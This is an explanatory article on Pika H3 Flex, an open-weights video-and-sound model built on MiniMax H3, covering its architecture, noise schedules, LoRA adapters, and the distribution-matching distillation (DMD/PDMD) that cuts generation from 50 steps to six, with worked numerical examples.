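# Pika H3 Flex, a video model that generates picture and sound in six steps

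## What Pika released and how a video model makes a clip

Pika H3 Flex is an AI model that generates video clips of about 5 to 15 seconds and their sound, including dialogue, effects and music. A user types a description of a scene and can add pictures, footage or recordings for the model to follow. Pika, an American company that makes AI video tools, released the model on October 29, 2026. H3 Flex is a further-trained version of MiniMax H3, whose parameters the Chinese company MiniMax had put online about three months earlier. The main difference between the two is speed, because H3 Flex builds a clip in six processing steps and H3 takes 50.

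### The release

Sources differ slightly on the release date. A newsletter item, gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026), was published on October 29 at 17:08 Universal Time and gives that date. A column on a Chinese investor site, 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*, gives October 30. The difference is probably due to time zones, since it was already past 1 a.m. on October 30 in Shanghai when the newsletter item appeared. Reports of a November release go by the date of press coverage, such as a Polish technology site's article from November 2, Spider's Web's *Wygenerujesz film szybciej, niż go obejrzysz. Pika H3 Flex bije rekordy* (2026).

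Pika started in 2023. VentureBeat reported that version 1.5 of its video model made five-second clips. By 2026 the company also resold other firms' models. It offers developers more than 100 models for video, images, sound and text through one paid membership, and the menu above Pika's *Research Preview* (2026) lists H3 Flex beside rival video models and the original MiniMax H3.

H3 Flex produces 24 frames a second, so a 5-second clip has 120 frames and a 15-second clip has 360. Its native picture sizes are 480p and 768p, meaning 480 or 768 rows of pixels per frame. The sound is stereo. According to gen-ai.news, which summarizes the model card (the technical description published with a model), H3 Flex accepts up to 12 reference inputs at once. A reference is material that the output should resemble in some way, such as a photograph of an actor's face or footage with the right camera movement.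 The newsletter mentions only images and text as references, while 东方财富网 describes combinations of images, video and audio.

Pika's hosted version, which runs on the company's own computers, enlarges finished clips to 1080p, 2K or 4K. It can also split the soundtrack into dialogue, music, sound effects, foley (recreated everyday noises such as footsteps) and background ambience, so that an editor can adjust each separately. The downloadable package includes neither function. Gen-ai.news reports that the model card does not guarantee that the released package will reproduce Pika's showcase clips exactly.

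Most of the attention went to the model's reported speed. Pika said it generated 15 seconds of 768p video with sound in 7 seconds, which led Spider's Web to tell readers they could make a film faster than they could watch it. The 7 seconds covers only transformer time, the time spent in the large network at the center of the model. It excludes the rest of the wait between a user's request and a playable file.

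### From random noise to a finished clip

That large network is one of several components. The others exist mostly because raw video contains so much data. A widescreen frame of 1,344 by 768, roughly the size "768p" implies, has about a million pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers for its color. Over 360 frames, that comes to 1.1 billion numbers. Running a large network over all of them even once would be impractical, let alone 50 times.

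So the model works on a compressed version of the clip, which researchers call a latent. Suppose, for illustration, that the compression is 16-fold in height and width and 4-fold in time, and that the latent keeps 24 numbers at each remaining position. A block 16 pixels high, 16 wide and 4 frames deep contains 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 color values, which the latent would replace with 24 numbers. This 128-fold reduction would shrink the 15-second clip from 1.1 billion numbers to fewer than 9 million. The model also works on compressed sound.

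Compression on this scale works because video is repetitive. Neighboring pixels tend to match, and most of a frame carries over into the next, so a network can learn a short code from which it can rebuild the block fairly well. The rebuilt video usually loses some fine texture and small lettering, and later stages cannot restore detail that did not fit in the latent.

Generation starts with a latent full of random numbers, which would look like television static if turned into a picture. Over a series of denoising steps, the model moves this noise toward the latent of a plausible clip. The prompt and any references steer the result. Two runs with the same prompt give different clips because they start from different noise.

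A diffusion transformer does the denoising. A transformer, the network design also used in language models, splits its input into pieces and computes how each piece bears on the others. In a video model, each piece is a small region of the latent that covers a patch of the frame for a moment of the clip. Because the model relates pieces from different moments, a coat can stay the same color from the first second to the last. H3 Flex denoises picture and sound jointly, so the image of a slamming door can affect the timing of the bang. The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the clip. A 15-second clip has three times as many pieces as a 5-second one and, if every piece interacts with every other, nine times as many pairs.

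### What happens in one denoising step

To train the network, its developers blend the latent of a real clip with noise in a proportion called sigma. The blend is (1 − sigma) times the clean latent plus sigma times the noise, so it is the clean latent at sigma = 0 and pure noise at sigma = 1. From the blend alone, the network must estimate the noise minus the clean latent. Developers call this difference the velocity because it gives the direction and rate at which the blend changes as sigma increases.

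To generate a new clip, the model starts at sigma = 1 and works down to 0, using the estimated velocity at each stage. The simplest rule for doing so is the Euler update, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler:

x_next = x + (sigma_next − sigma) · v

Here x is the current draft of the latent, sigma is its noise level, and v is the velocity that the network estimates from x, sigma and the prompt. x_next is the draft at the next noise level, sigma_next. Since sigma_next is lower than sigma, the bracket is negative, and the update moves the draft away from the noise.

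Suppose the whole latent were a single number, the starting noise were 1, and the clean value the model should reach were 2. The velocity is the noise minus the clean value, or 1 − 2 = −1. A step from sigma = 1 to sigma = 0.5 gives 1 + (−0.5)(−1) = 1.5, which is halfway to the clean value. A single step from sigma = 1 to sigma = 0 gives 1 + (−1)(−1) = 2, which is the clean value.

With a perfect velocity, then, one step would be enough. But at the start, the network has no single right answer to predict. Thousands of different clips would fit "a dog runs along a beach", and pure noise doesn't indicate which one the model will generate. The estimate that minimizes the network's average error in training is the average of all those clips, which is blurry.

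More steps can get around this problem, even in the one-number model. Suppose two clean clips, 2 and −2, are equally likely, and the starting noise is again 1. The average of the two clips is 0, so the estimated velocity is 1 − 0 = 1, and a single step to sigma = 0 lands on 0, which is neither clip. With two steps, the first goes to sigma = 0.5 and gives a draft of 0.5. At this noise level, drafts made from the clip 2 scatter around 1, and drafts made from −2 scatter around −1. A draft of 0.5 is much more likely to come from the clip 2 (the odds are about 55 to 1 if the noise follows a standard bell curve). The best estimate of the clean clip is now 1.93, and the second step lands there, close to 2. The first step went only part of the way toward the average, so the second could start from a new estimate that favored one clip.

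Real latents have millions of numbers and aren't limited to two clear alternatives, so they take longer to settle. Early steps tend to fix the scene's layout and broad movements, and later steps add fine detail such as faces and fabric.

### Why fewer steps cost accuracy

The velocity changes as the draft changes, so the path from noise to clip is a curve. The Euler update approximates this curve with straight lines. It uses the velocity at the start of each step for the entire step, even if the true direction changes along the way.

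A standard calculus exercise gives an idea of the size of the error. In the equation dx/dt = −x, a quantity x shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. If x starts at 1, its exact value after one unit of time is 0.368. Euler's method with six steps multiplies x by 5/6 at each step and ends at 0.335. Every step overshoots a little because it uses the starting rate throughout, while the true rate slows as x shrinks.

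| Number of Euler steps | Result | Error against the exact 0.368 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.364 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.335 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Going from 50 steps to six makes each step about eight times longer and the error about nine times larger. This is typical of the method, because the error grows roughly in proportion to step length when the steps are reasonably short.

Running the original H3 with six steps instead of 50, and changing nothing else, would also give a rougher approximation to the path that MiniMax trained it to follow. But the 9% figure is not a forecast for video, because a diffusion transformer's velocity changes in far more complicated ways than −x, developers can space the steps unevenly so that more of them fall where the path bends, and a numerical error in a latent may ruin a hand or not show up at all.

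Using fewer steps reduces computation, because each step needs at least one run of the diffusion transformer. Researchers call each run a function evaluation and the total the number of function evaluations (NFE). At one evaluation per step, six steps take 12% as much transformer computation as 50. To counter the loss of accuracy from taking fewer steps, Pika used step distillation, a further round of training in which a fast copy of the model learns to reach in a few long steps the result that the original reaches in many short ones.

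### Turning the latent back into pictures and sound

When sigma reaches 0, the model has a finished latent, which still has to be turned into pictures and sound. A separate network, the decoder, expands each small group of numbers into a block of pixels. Another network turns the sound latent into an audio waveform. Software then combines the pictures and sound in a video file.

The decoder runs once per clip, whether denoising took 50 steps or six, so it takes up a larger share of the total time as denoising gets faster. Decoding alone can take longer than the clip takes to watch. In the same week as H3 Flex, researchers from Nvidia and MIT published a tool that redraws H3's drafts at higher resolution. In their test on one Nvidia B200 chip, 东方财富网 reports, the ordinary decoder took around 15 seconds to decode a clip of about 5 seconds at 2K, and the team's own fast decoder took about 1.6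 seconds. H3 Flex natively produces a smaller picture, so these figures do not give its decoding time.

### Adapters

Pika released adapters for H3 and the code to run them. The most common kind of adapter is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

Most of what a network has learned sits in large grids of numbers, its weights. A grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (a plausible size for one layer, used here only as an illustration) has 16.8 million of them. Ordinary further training would adjust every one. LoRA training leaves the original grid W alone and learns a correction to it, in the form of two thin grids multiplied together:

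W_new = W + B · A

If B has 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 4,096 columns, their product is a grid the same size as W and can be added to it. B and A together hold only about 524,000 numbers, about 3% as many as W. The correction's rank is 64. A low rank limits how intricate the change can be, but in practice this often matters less than one might expect, because a network that can already make video needs only a simple adjustment.

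LoRAs are useful partly because their files are small. A developer can also add the correction to the original weights once, before generating anything, and the network then runs exactly as fast as before. According to 东方财富网, Pika did this with the LoRAs from its last stage of training, and the merged model still needed only six steps.

The package has two sets of adapters. One is for clips generated from text, optionally with fixed first and last frames, and the other is for clips that follow references. Pika also supplies a workflow for ComfyUI, a program for connecting image and video models on screen, and supports Diffusers, a widely used code library from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

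Other developers have built on H3 in much the same way. videorebirth's *hyperflow* is an adapter that runs H3 in eight steps. The Nvidia and MIT team froze H3's transformer and trained only a new LoRA for redrawing detail, then merged it with other people's adapters. Combining adapters is convenient, but one trained on its own may not work well with others.

### Open weights

All of this depends on MiniMax having published H3's weights. A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware. With a closed model, users have to send requests to the owner's computers. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, had H3 running on a MacBook Pro two days after its release, using a version that another group had converted for Apple's chips.

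Anyone with a copy of H3's weights can also change them by training the model further on particular footage, a recurring character or a visual style, as The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out. Pika's work on H3 Flex is a large-scale example of such training.

H3's weights are open, but their licence is fairly restrictive. The Decoder reports that it permits commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue. According to the notice videorebirth attaches to its adapter, the licence also does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea or the United States unless MiniMax gives separate authorization. An adapter works only with its underlying model, so these terms matter to anyone who wants to run H3 Flex at home.

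## MiniMax H3, the model that H3 Flex is built on

Pika built H3 Flex on MiniMax H3 rather than on one of its own video models, such as Pika 2.5. According to *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running the model with the server software SGLang, H3 Flex consists of MiniMax H3 plus two LoRA adapters. SGLang downloads the adapters, about 5.5 GB in total, from Pika and takes everything else from MiniMax's files. Each adapter has roughly 700 million parameters, about 2% as many as the transformer it modifies.

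MiniMax's earlier video models were Hailuo 01 and Hailuo 02. MiniMax released H3's weights on August 3, 2026, the first time it had done so for a video model (Rob and Rolland, 2026, *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI*). In its launch post, MiniMax said it had given up the Hailuo 02 design, despite that design's advantages, because it wanted a simpler network for a wider range of tasks. Developers had often built separate models for animating a photograph, copying a movement and editing footage. MiniMax trained H3 on all of these tasks together, and also on making still images and making sound without pictures.

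### The networks inside H3

Besides the diffusion transformer, H3 uses an encoder for the prompt and two autoencoders, one for picture and one for sound. An autoencoder has a network that compresses data into a latent and a decoder that reverses the compression. The sizes below come from vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, instructions for another server program, and assume 16 bits per number.

| Network | Job | Size |
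|---|---|---|
| Prompt encoder | Converts text and images into numbers that the transformer can use | 51.5 GB |
| Diffusion transformer | Denoises picture and sound | 66.3 GB |
| Video autoencoder | Compresses reference footage and decodes the finished picture | about 10 GB |
| Audio autoencoder | Does the same for sound | about 0.6 GB |

That adds up to about 128 GB. A high-end home graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, so home users shrink the networks or move parts of them in and out of the card's memory during generation.

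The prompt encoder is Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. H3 uses the numbers inside Qwen's 50th layer rather than the reply Qwen would write. These numbers already capture much of how the words and images relate to one another.

According to MiniMax's model card, H3 compresses video 16-fold in height and width and 4-fold in time, with 24 numbers per position, the same figures used in the earlier illustration. The transformer groups the latent positions into two-by-two squares, so each of its pieces, or tokens, covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. A frame of 1,344 by 768 pixels divides into 42 × 24 = 1,008 such squares, so a 15-second clip has roughly 90,000 tokens.

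If every token interacts with every other, there are about 8 billion pairs. AMD, which adapted H3 to its own chips, lists 50 main layers with 56 attention heads each, and each head compares the tokens in every pair. One denoising step on a 15-second clip therefore involves more than 20 trillion comparisons.

In the last stage of training, MiniMax prepared H3 for sparse attention, which saves some of this work by skipping many of the pairs. But the first open release supported only full attention, so outside developers who timed the original H3 with that code measured a slower version than MiniMax had designed.

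The transformer has about 33 billion parameters, and some 13 billion of them do nothing but adjust it to the current noise level. The same network has to handle pure noise and an almost finished clip, which call for different treatment. Each layer therefore rescales and shifts its numbers by amounts that depend on the noise level sigma. In simplified form:

h_new = (1 + a(sigma)) · h + b(sigma)

Here h stands for the numbers passing through the layer, and the 13 billion parameters produce a and b. This technique is called adaptive layer normalization, or AdaLN. Since a and b don't depend on the prompt, a server with a fixed schedule can compute them once, store the results and leave those 13 billion parameters out of the graphics card's memory. The other 20 billion are used for the computation that differs from clip to clip.

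### Picture and sound in one sequence

H3 generates picture and sound jointly, with a single run of the transformer estimating the velocity of both. vLLM (2026) describes the input as one packed sequence containing the prompt, any references, and the noisy video and audio latents.

In an attention head, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The head compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, both picture and sound, and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average the values, and the layer updates the token with the result. A sound token two seconds into the clip can therefore draw heavily on the picture tokens that show a hammer hitting a nail at that moment, and those picture tokens can draw on the sound. Position codes mark each token's time, which helps the network learn to link simultaneous events.

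MiniMax H3 uses the same attention and feed-forward weights for picture and sound. (The feed-forward part of each layer processes tokens one at a time.) Only the input layers, the output layers and the AdaLN parameters are separate.

When the model generates a clip of a drummer, for example, the picture and sound latents both start as noise. The first step gives only a vague estimate of an arm movement and a rhythm. If a beat starts to form at two seconds in the draft soundtrack, the next estimate of the picture can bring the stick down then. A movement in the draft picture can also shift the beat. Over the following steps, the two drafts become more definite as they adjust to each other.

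Sound adds very little to the computation. H3's audio autoencoder produces 40 positions per second for each stereo channel. Fifteen seconds of sound therefore takes at most 1,200 tokens, compared with about 90,000 for the picture.

The alternative to generating picture and sound together is to finish a silent video and have a second model add the sound. That model can match footsteps to the feet on screen, but it can't change the picture to fit the sound. If the silent clip shows lips moving for two seconds and the line takes three to say, the speech will be either rushed or out of sync. However, separate generation lets an editor redo the sound without changing the picture and choose a model that specializes in audio. H3 produces voices, effects and music as a single stereo track, and splitting them apart, as Pika's hosted version does, takes extra processing.

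Joint denoising doesn't guarantee good synchronization. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested H3 at 50 steps on 387 prompts in *PDMD*, a paper on a few-step version of the model. They measured an average gap of 0.80 seconds between sound and picture using Synchformer, a network trained to estimate that gap. Anyone would notice a gap that long in speech. The average probably overstates H3's error, because rain or background music often has no visible event to line up with, so the estimates for such clips are close to guesses. The comparison also included no system that adds sound afterward, so it doesn't show how much joint generation helps.

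### Why picture and sound have different noise levels

Although picture and sound go through the transformer together, they are not equally noisy at a given step. H3 starts from a shared series of base noise levels that falls from 1 to 0, and converts each level with a formula common in image and video models:

sigma = s · u / (1 + (s − 1) · u)

Here u is the base level and s is a constant called the shift. When s = 1, sigma equals u. A larger s keeps sigma high for longer. MiniMax set s to 12 for video and 3 for audio, and Pika kept both values. SGLang lists the six base levels that Pika trained H3 Flex for, and the formula converts them to the noise levels at which each step starts.

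| Step of H3 Flex | Base level | Picture noise level | Sound noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

At the start of the fourth step, the draft picture is still 80% noise, while the draft soundtrack is half noise. The original H3 has the same imbalance, spread over many more steps. According to vLLM, the picture's noise level stays above 0.97 for the first 14 of the 49 transformer runs in its 50-step setting. By the same formula, the sound stays above 0.97 for only five. (vLLM counts 50 noise levels and the 49 runs between them. SGLang's current version makes 50 runs.)

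The usual reason for a high shift is that noise obscures large pictures less easily. Averaging 100 noisy copies of the same number reduces the noise tenfold, and a video latent contains many nearly equal values. A bright sky above a dark field would be easy to make out in a draft that was half noise. To settle the layout gradually, the model has to take many of its steps at noise levels high enough to obscure it. The sound latent is far smaller and has fewer values to average, so moderate noise obscures it. This argument fits MiniMax's choice of a higher shift for video than for sound, but it doesn't determine the exact values, 12 and 3, which more likely came from experiments.

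Software for H3 has to track separate noise schedules for picture and sound. ComfyUI passes the two shifts to the transformer, which derives the sound schedule from the shared base levels. LarryVrh (2026), in *MiniMax-H3 Turbo LoRA*, the description of a community adapter, describes this as integrating each stream "on its own clock". In an Euler update from base level 0.50 to 0.25, the picture's noise level falls by 0.12 and the sound's by 0.25. A program that used the picture's schedule for both would remove only about half as much noise from the sound as it should in that step.

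MiniMax reduced the computation H3 needs before Pika started work on H3 Flex. Many diffusion models run the network twice in each step, once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerate the difference between the two outputs so that the result follows the prompt more closely. MiniMax trained the released weights to produce the exaggerated result in a single run, a technique called guidance distillation. H3's 50 steps therefore take about 50 network runs, or function evaluations, instead of 100.

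The example ComfyUI workflow in MiniMax's deployment guide defaults to 20 steps rather than 50 for clips made from text or a first frame. Going from 20 steps to six cuts the number of transformer runs by 70%, compared with 88% when starting from 50.

### The two variants

MiniMax released two sets of transformer weights. FL2VA ("first and last frame to video and audio") works from text alone or from text plus an opening frame, a closing frame or both. Ref2VA ("reference to video and audio") also accepts reference material that doesn't have to appear as a specific frame. In MiniMax's example, a prompt takes a camera movement from a video, a character from a picture and a singing voice from a recording.

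A Ref2VA request can include up to nine images, three video clips and three recordings, with a maximum of 12 files in total. A request with a recording must also include at least one image or video. The total matches H3 Flex's limit of 12 references, and the file types support 东方财富网's account that these references can include video and audio. SGLang has timed H3 Flex on a request with a reference video and two images.

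References make a clip slower to generate, since they join the packed sequence and every layer has to process them. In SGLang's test, the long sequence accounted for most of the time. A generation time measured for a clip made from text alone therefore doesn't apply to a clip with references, even if both have the same length and number of steps.

The FL2VA and Ref2VA variants have the same architecture and differ only in training, according to *MiniMax H3 Hybrid (fl2va base + ref2va reference pathway)*, the description of a community model that merges them. The merged model's maker found FL2VA's picture and sound noticeably better and wanted to combine that quality with Ref2VA's handling of references. This is one user's judgment, but MiniMax also warns that the two files are not interchangeable.

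Pika made two adapters because a LoRA corrects the particular weights it was trained with, and these differ between FL2VA and Ref2VA. Pika's fl2va adapter could be added to Ref2VA, because the weight matrices have the same shape, but the result would be a set of weights that Pika never trained.

SGLang also keeps Pika's adapters separate from the base weights by default. Merging them would save some computation at every step, but rounding would lose about a third of the adapters' correction, by SGLang's estimate. The 16-bit format that SGLang would use for the merged weights has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so adding a correction of 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing.

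### The three parts of MiniMax's system

The transformer and its supporting networks make up H3-Base, the middle part of a three-part system. On MiniMax's service, H3-Context-IR prepares the request, H3-Base generates a 768p clip, and H3-Regenerate-2K raises the clip's resolution. MiniMax released weights only for H3-Base and offers the other two as paid or hosted services through its API.

H3-Context-IR (IR stands for "intermediate representation") turns a request into a detailed script. In an example from MiniMax's model card, the script for a 10-second scene on a starship is several hundred words long. It divides the scene into two shots, places the cut at 4.5 seconds, describes the captain's hair and uniform, and covers the sound effects and music separately. For requests with references, H3-Context-IR also specifies which file supplies the face, the voice or the movement, and it can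 fill in details the user left out.

MiniMax considers this stage critical to the quality of the result, but left H3-Context-IR out of the release because it depends on several models and services that run on MiniMax's own computers. People who run H3 locally can write such scripts themselves using MiniMax's prompting guide, or have a language model do it. Wang and colleagues gave the guide to Qwen3.8-27B, which rewrote each of their 387 test prompts once. They used the same rewritten prompts for every video model they compared, so that differences between the models' results would not come from the scripts.

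H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the 768p clip back into H3 with the original prompt and references, and H3 generates the clip again at 2K. An ordinary upscaler enlarges the finished video and estimates the missing detail. If the small print on a bottle's label is illegible in the 768p clip, for example, an upscaler has only that illegible print to work from, while H3 can take the lettering from a photograph of the bottle that the user supplied as a reference.

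In *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler?* on MiniMax's model page, AlperKTS asked when the upscaler would be released and was told it would follow once the technology was stable. AlperKTS also suggested that it might not need a new model, since H3-Base could in principle take its own low-resolution clip as input. MiniMax does say the method reuses the base model, but users would still need the procedure.

Someone who runs H3 at home therefore gets 768p clips and has to supply the script. MiniMax documents a setup in which the user's computer runs H3-Base and MiniMax's servers do the rest, but the user then has to send the request and the clip to those servers. Pika's adapters modify only the transformer in H3-Base, so the downloadable H3 Flex has the same limits. For higher resolution, its users can use Pika's hosted version or separate tools such as the one from Nvidia and MIT.

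## The theory of cutting 50 steps to six

Pika cut the steps from 50 to six with a training method called Projected Distribution Matching Distillation (PDMD), according to 东方财富网, which cites Pika's technical blog. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego and ByteDance published PDMD in September 2026 and tested it on H3 with four steps. The 东方财富网 column gives no training settings for H3 Flex, so Pika may have changed some details of the published method.

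PDMD is a small change to Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD), a method Pika already knew. Carnegie Mellon's *Accelerating Video Generation through Distillation* (2025) describes a project with Nvidia and Pika to train a four-step video generator for Pika's service using DMD. Pika also used a slow teacher model to train a faster student for its sound-effects model, Pika SFX.

### Why the original model fails at six steps

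Running the original H3 in fewer steps makes each step longer and its errors larger, as the earlier calculus exercise illustrated. *MiniMax H3 Turbo*, which describes a community adapter that runs H3 in four steps (not LarryVrh's similarly named one), says that skipping steps is not enough because velocity errors build up.

Wang and colleagues ran two unmodified models in four steps to see how much worse they got. The percentage of clips with substantial movement, a score called dynamic degree, fell from 66.67 to 44.44 for H3 and from 68.61 to 18.61 for Wan2.1, a much smaller video model. According to CMU, naively compressing the path into fewer steps also tends to make video over-smoothed and low in contrast. Estimates that average over many possible clips would have both effects. For example, averaging a clip of a dog running left with one of it running right would leave little movement.

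A few-step adapter doesn't make each step faster. In the comparisons for *MiniMax H3 Turbo*, a 10-second clip took about three minutes to generate in four steps, with or without the adapter.

### What the student learns

In step distillation, researchers call the fast copy the student and the slow original the teacher. The student can take longer steps without being a larger network because its training has a different goal.

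In the earlier one-number model, where the clean clips are 2 and −2, a single step landed on their average, 0. A student could instead learn to turn every positive starting noise into 2 and every negative one into −2. Positive and negative noise are equally common, so the student would make each clip half the time, as it should, in only one step.

DMD tries to give the student the teacher's distribution, which is the range of clips the teacher can make for a prompt and how often it makes each kind. The two models don't have to turn the same starting noise into the same clip. Training needs no real footage, because the student supplies the clips. For H3, Wang and colleagues used 248,000 written prompts.

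### One round of DMD

DMD began as a method for images, and *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, 2025) adapted it to video. It uses the student, the teacher with its weights fixed, and a critic that learns what the student currently produces. All three work on latents, so "clip" below means a clip in its compressed form.

A round starts with the student making a clip, x_0, from a prompt and random noise. The training program then adds fresh noise to the finished clip:

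x_t = alpha_t · x_0 + sigma_t · epsilon

Here epsilon is the new noise, and alpha_t and sigma_t are the amounts of clip and noise at a randomly chosen noise level t. In H3's blend, alpha_t is 1 − sigma_t.

The teacher and the critic each compute a score for this noisy clip. A score in this sense is a direction, not a grade. It is the direction in which a small change to the noisy clip would raise its probability fastest, and its length gives the rate of increase (formally, it is the gradient of the log probability). The teacher's score concerns the probability of noisy clips made from the teacher's output, and the critic's score does the same for the student's output. Neither network has to calculate a probability, because a prediction of the clean clip is enough to work out the score:

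score = (alpha_t · predicted clean clip − x_t) / sigma_t²

The training program subtracts one score from the other:

d = s_critic − s_teacher

Both scores contain the same x_t, which cancels, leaving the critic's clean prediction minus the teacher's, times alpha_t / sigma_t². The program then adjusts the student's parameters to move its clip slightly in the direction of −d, toward the teacher's prediction and away from the critic's.

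Suppose the student in the one-number model makes the clip 2 in 90% of cases and −2 in the other 10%. It has just made a 2, and the added noise moves it to 0, halfway between the two clips. A good critic predicts the average of the student's clips, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. The teacher makes both clips equally often, so it predicts 0. The update therefore pushes the student's clip down toward −2, which the student makes too rarely. If the student made both clips equally often, the two predictions would agree and there would be no push. Without the critic, the teacher's score alone would draw every clip toward the most probable ones, and the student's clips would become less varied.

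To complete the round, the program adds noise to new student clips and trains the critic to recover the clean versions. Wang and colleagues updated the critic five times for every student update on H3, and once for every student update on Wan2.1.

Over many rounds, DMD approximately minimizes a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

average over the student's clips of log(p_student / p_teacher)

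The two p's are the probabilities that each model makes a given clip. The average covers only clips that the student makes, so the penalty is mild if the student never makes some kinds of clip. A student that made only clip 2, which the teacher makes half the time, would have a divergence of log(1 / 0.5), or about 0.69. A student that occasionally made a clip the teacher never makes would have an infinite divergence. A few-step model can therefore lose variety while each of its clips looks fine, and a user would notice only after running the same prompt several times.

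### How critic errors build up

All of this assumes that the critic models the student's output exactly, but the critic is only an approximation, even when the student is fixed. The student also changes with every update, so the critic is always somewhat out of date. Its error goes directly into d and from there into the student.

Suppose the critic underestimates the color saturation of the student's clips by 5%. The student keeps changing until the critic's prediction matches the teacher's, and by then the clips are about 5% too saturated. The critic then learns from those clips, and if it underestimates their saturation again, the colors become stronger still. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of decline on H3, where ordinary DMD produced visibly oversaturated clips from 500 training iterations onward and the textures became unnatural. Neither this example nor their proofs, which concern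 the size and direction of errors in general, explain why the errors should favor stronger color over weaker.

They also analyzed the effect of delay in a simplified model with two kinds of clip. Let Delta be the amount by which the student's share of one kind exceeds the correct share. An up-to-date critic would shrink this excess at a rate lambda. A critic that lags by a time tau responds to an earlier excess:

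rate of change of Delta at time u = −lambda · Delta(u − tau)

Delayed correction can make the student overshoot, much as a person keeps turning a shower tap after the water is hot enough because the pipe is slow. The overshoot dies away if the correction rate, lambda, times the delay, tau, is less than pi/2 (about 1.57). Above that, the swings grow. At a correction rate of 10% per iteration, the student settles with a delay of 10 iterations, where the product is 1, but not with a delay of 20, where it is 2.

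DMD2, an earlier revision of DMD, trains the critic more often so that it lags less behind the student. It also adds a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the student's clips from good examples. Both changes increase the computation needed for training.

### PDMD's change to the update

PDMD estimates the critic's error from numbers that DMD has already computed. The critic's score converts back into its prediction of the clean clip, x_c = (x_t + sigma_t² · s_critic) / alpha_t. The training program also has the clip that the student actually made, x_0. PDMD takes the difference, r = x_c − x_0, and removes the part of d that lies along it:

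d_new = d − (d·r / r·r) r

The dot in d·r means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The total is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, as d_new and r always are. The change takes one line of code and no extra network runs. It affects only training, so the finished model uses the same amount of computation to generate a clip as one trained with DMD.

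It isn't obvious that r has anything to do with the critic's error, since even a perfect critic would rarely predict the student's clip exactly. Many different clips, each with different added noise, could have led to the same noisy clip. The critic's training penalizes squared error, so its best prediction is the mean of those clips. Call this mean c. An imperfect critic predicts c + e, where e is its error. The clip that the student actually made is c + xi, where xi is that clip's own deviation from the mean. Then:

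r = (c + e) − (c + xi) = e − xi

For a fixed noisy clip, the deviations xi average to zero, so r averages to e and is an unbiased estimate of the critic's error. If two student clips with values 1 and 3 are equally likely to have produced a noisy input, a perfect critic predicts their average, 2. A critic that predicts 2.5 has an error of 0.5. The difference r is 1.5 when the true clip was 1 and −0.5 when it was 3, and these average 0.5.

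But the same noisy clip almost never appears twice in training, so training can't take this average. Each update has only one value of r, which may be far from e.

### How much error the projection removes

A squared cosine measures the share of the error that PDMD removes from one update. If r points exactly along e, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 and the whole error goes. If they are perpendicular, none of it does. Wang and colleagues measure this share in squared length and prove that its average, for a fixed noisy clip, is at least

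||e||² / (||e||² + tr Sigma)

||e||² is the squared length of the critic's error. Sigma is the covariance matrix of the clips that could lie behind the noisy one, and its trace, tr Sigma, is their average squared distance from the mean. The proof uses the fact that e·r averages ||e||² while r·r averages ||e||² + tr Sigma. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about products and squares, turns those two averages into the bound.

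The projection helps most when the critic's error is large. When the squared error equals the spread of the clips, the projection removes at least half of the squared error on average, which would make the error about 29% shorter. The guaranteed share rises to 75% when the squared error is three times the spread, and falls to 10% when it is one-ninth of the spread.

The guarantee covers the critic's error in one update. It doesn't prove that the student will end up with the teacher's distribution or that six steps are enough for good video.

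### A worked example

Suppose a latent has only two numbers, and alpha_t and sigma_t are both 1, so that an error in the critic's clean prediction causes an error of the same size in its score. Suppose also that a perfect critic would give the ideal update, (0, 4). The actual critic has an error of (3, 0), so DMD's update is (3, 4). Its squared distance from the ideal is 3² = 9.

Suppose r = (3, 1), which points mostly along the error. Then:

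- d·r = 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 13
- r·r = 3² + 1² = 10
- d_new = (3, 4) − 1.3 × (3, 1) = (−0.9, 2.7)

The squared distance of (−0.9, 2.7) from (0, 4) is 0.81 + 1.69 = 2.5, down from 9. The projection removed 90% of the squared error, leaving 0.9, but it also removed 10% of the squared ideal update, which adds 1.6. Most of the remaining squared distance is therefore lost signal. This is because the example has only two dimensions, where any line is likely to run partly along the ideal update. If the loss were 0.1%, as it might be with thousands of dimensions, the remaining squared distance would be about 0.92.

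A different r can make the update worse. If r were (0, 3), the projection would remove the whole ideal update and leave only the error, (3, 0). The squared distance would rise from 9 to 25.

Subtracting all of r would have worked better in the first case, giving (0, 3) at a squared distance of 1, because r is nearly all error there. But subtraction also adds the clip's own deviation to the update. With alpha_t and sigma_t at 1, the average squared distance after subtraction is tr Sigma, so subtraction is worse than plain DMD whenever tr Sigma exceeds ||e||². The best fixed fraction of r to subtract is ||e||² / (||e||² + tr Sigma), which depends on the error e, and nobody can observe e during training. In high dimensions, and under the assumptions below, the projection's coefficient is close to this fraction.

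### What the stronger result assumes

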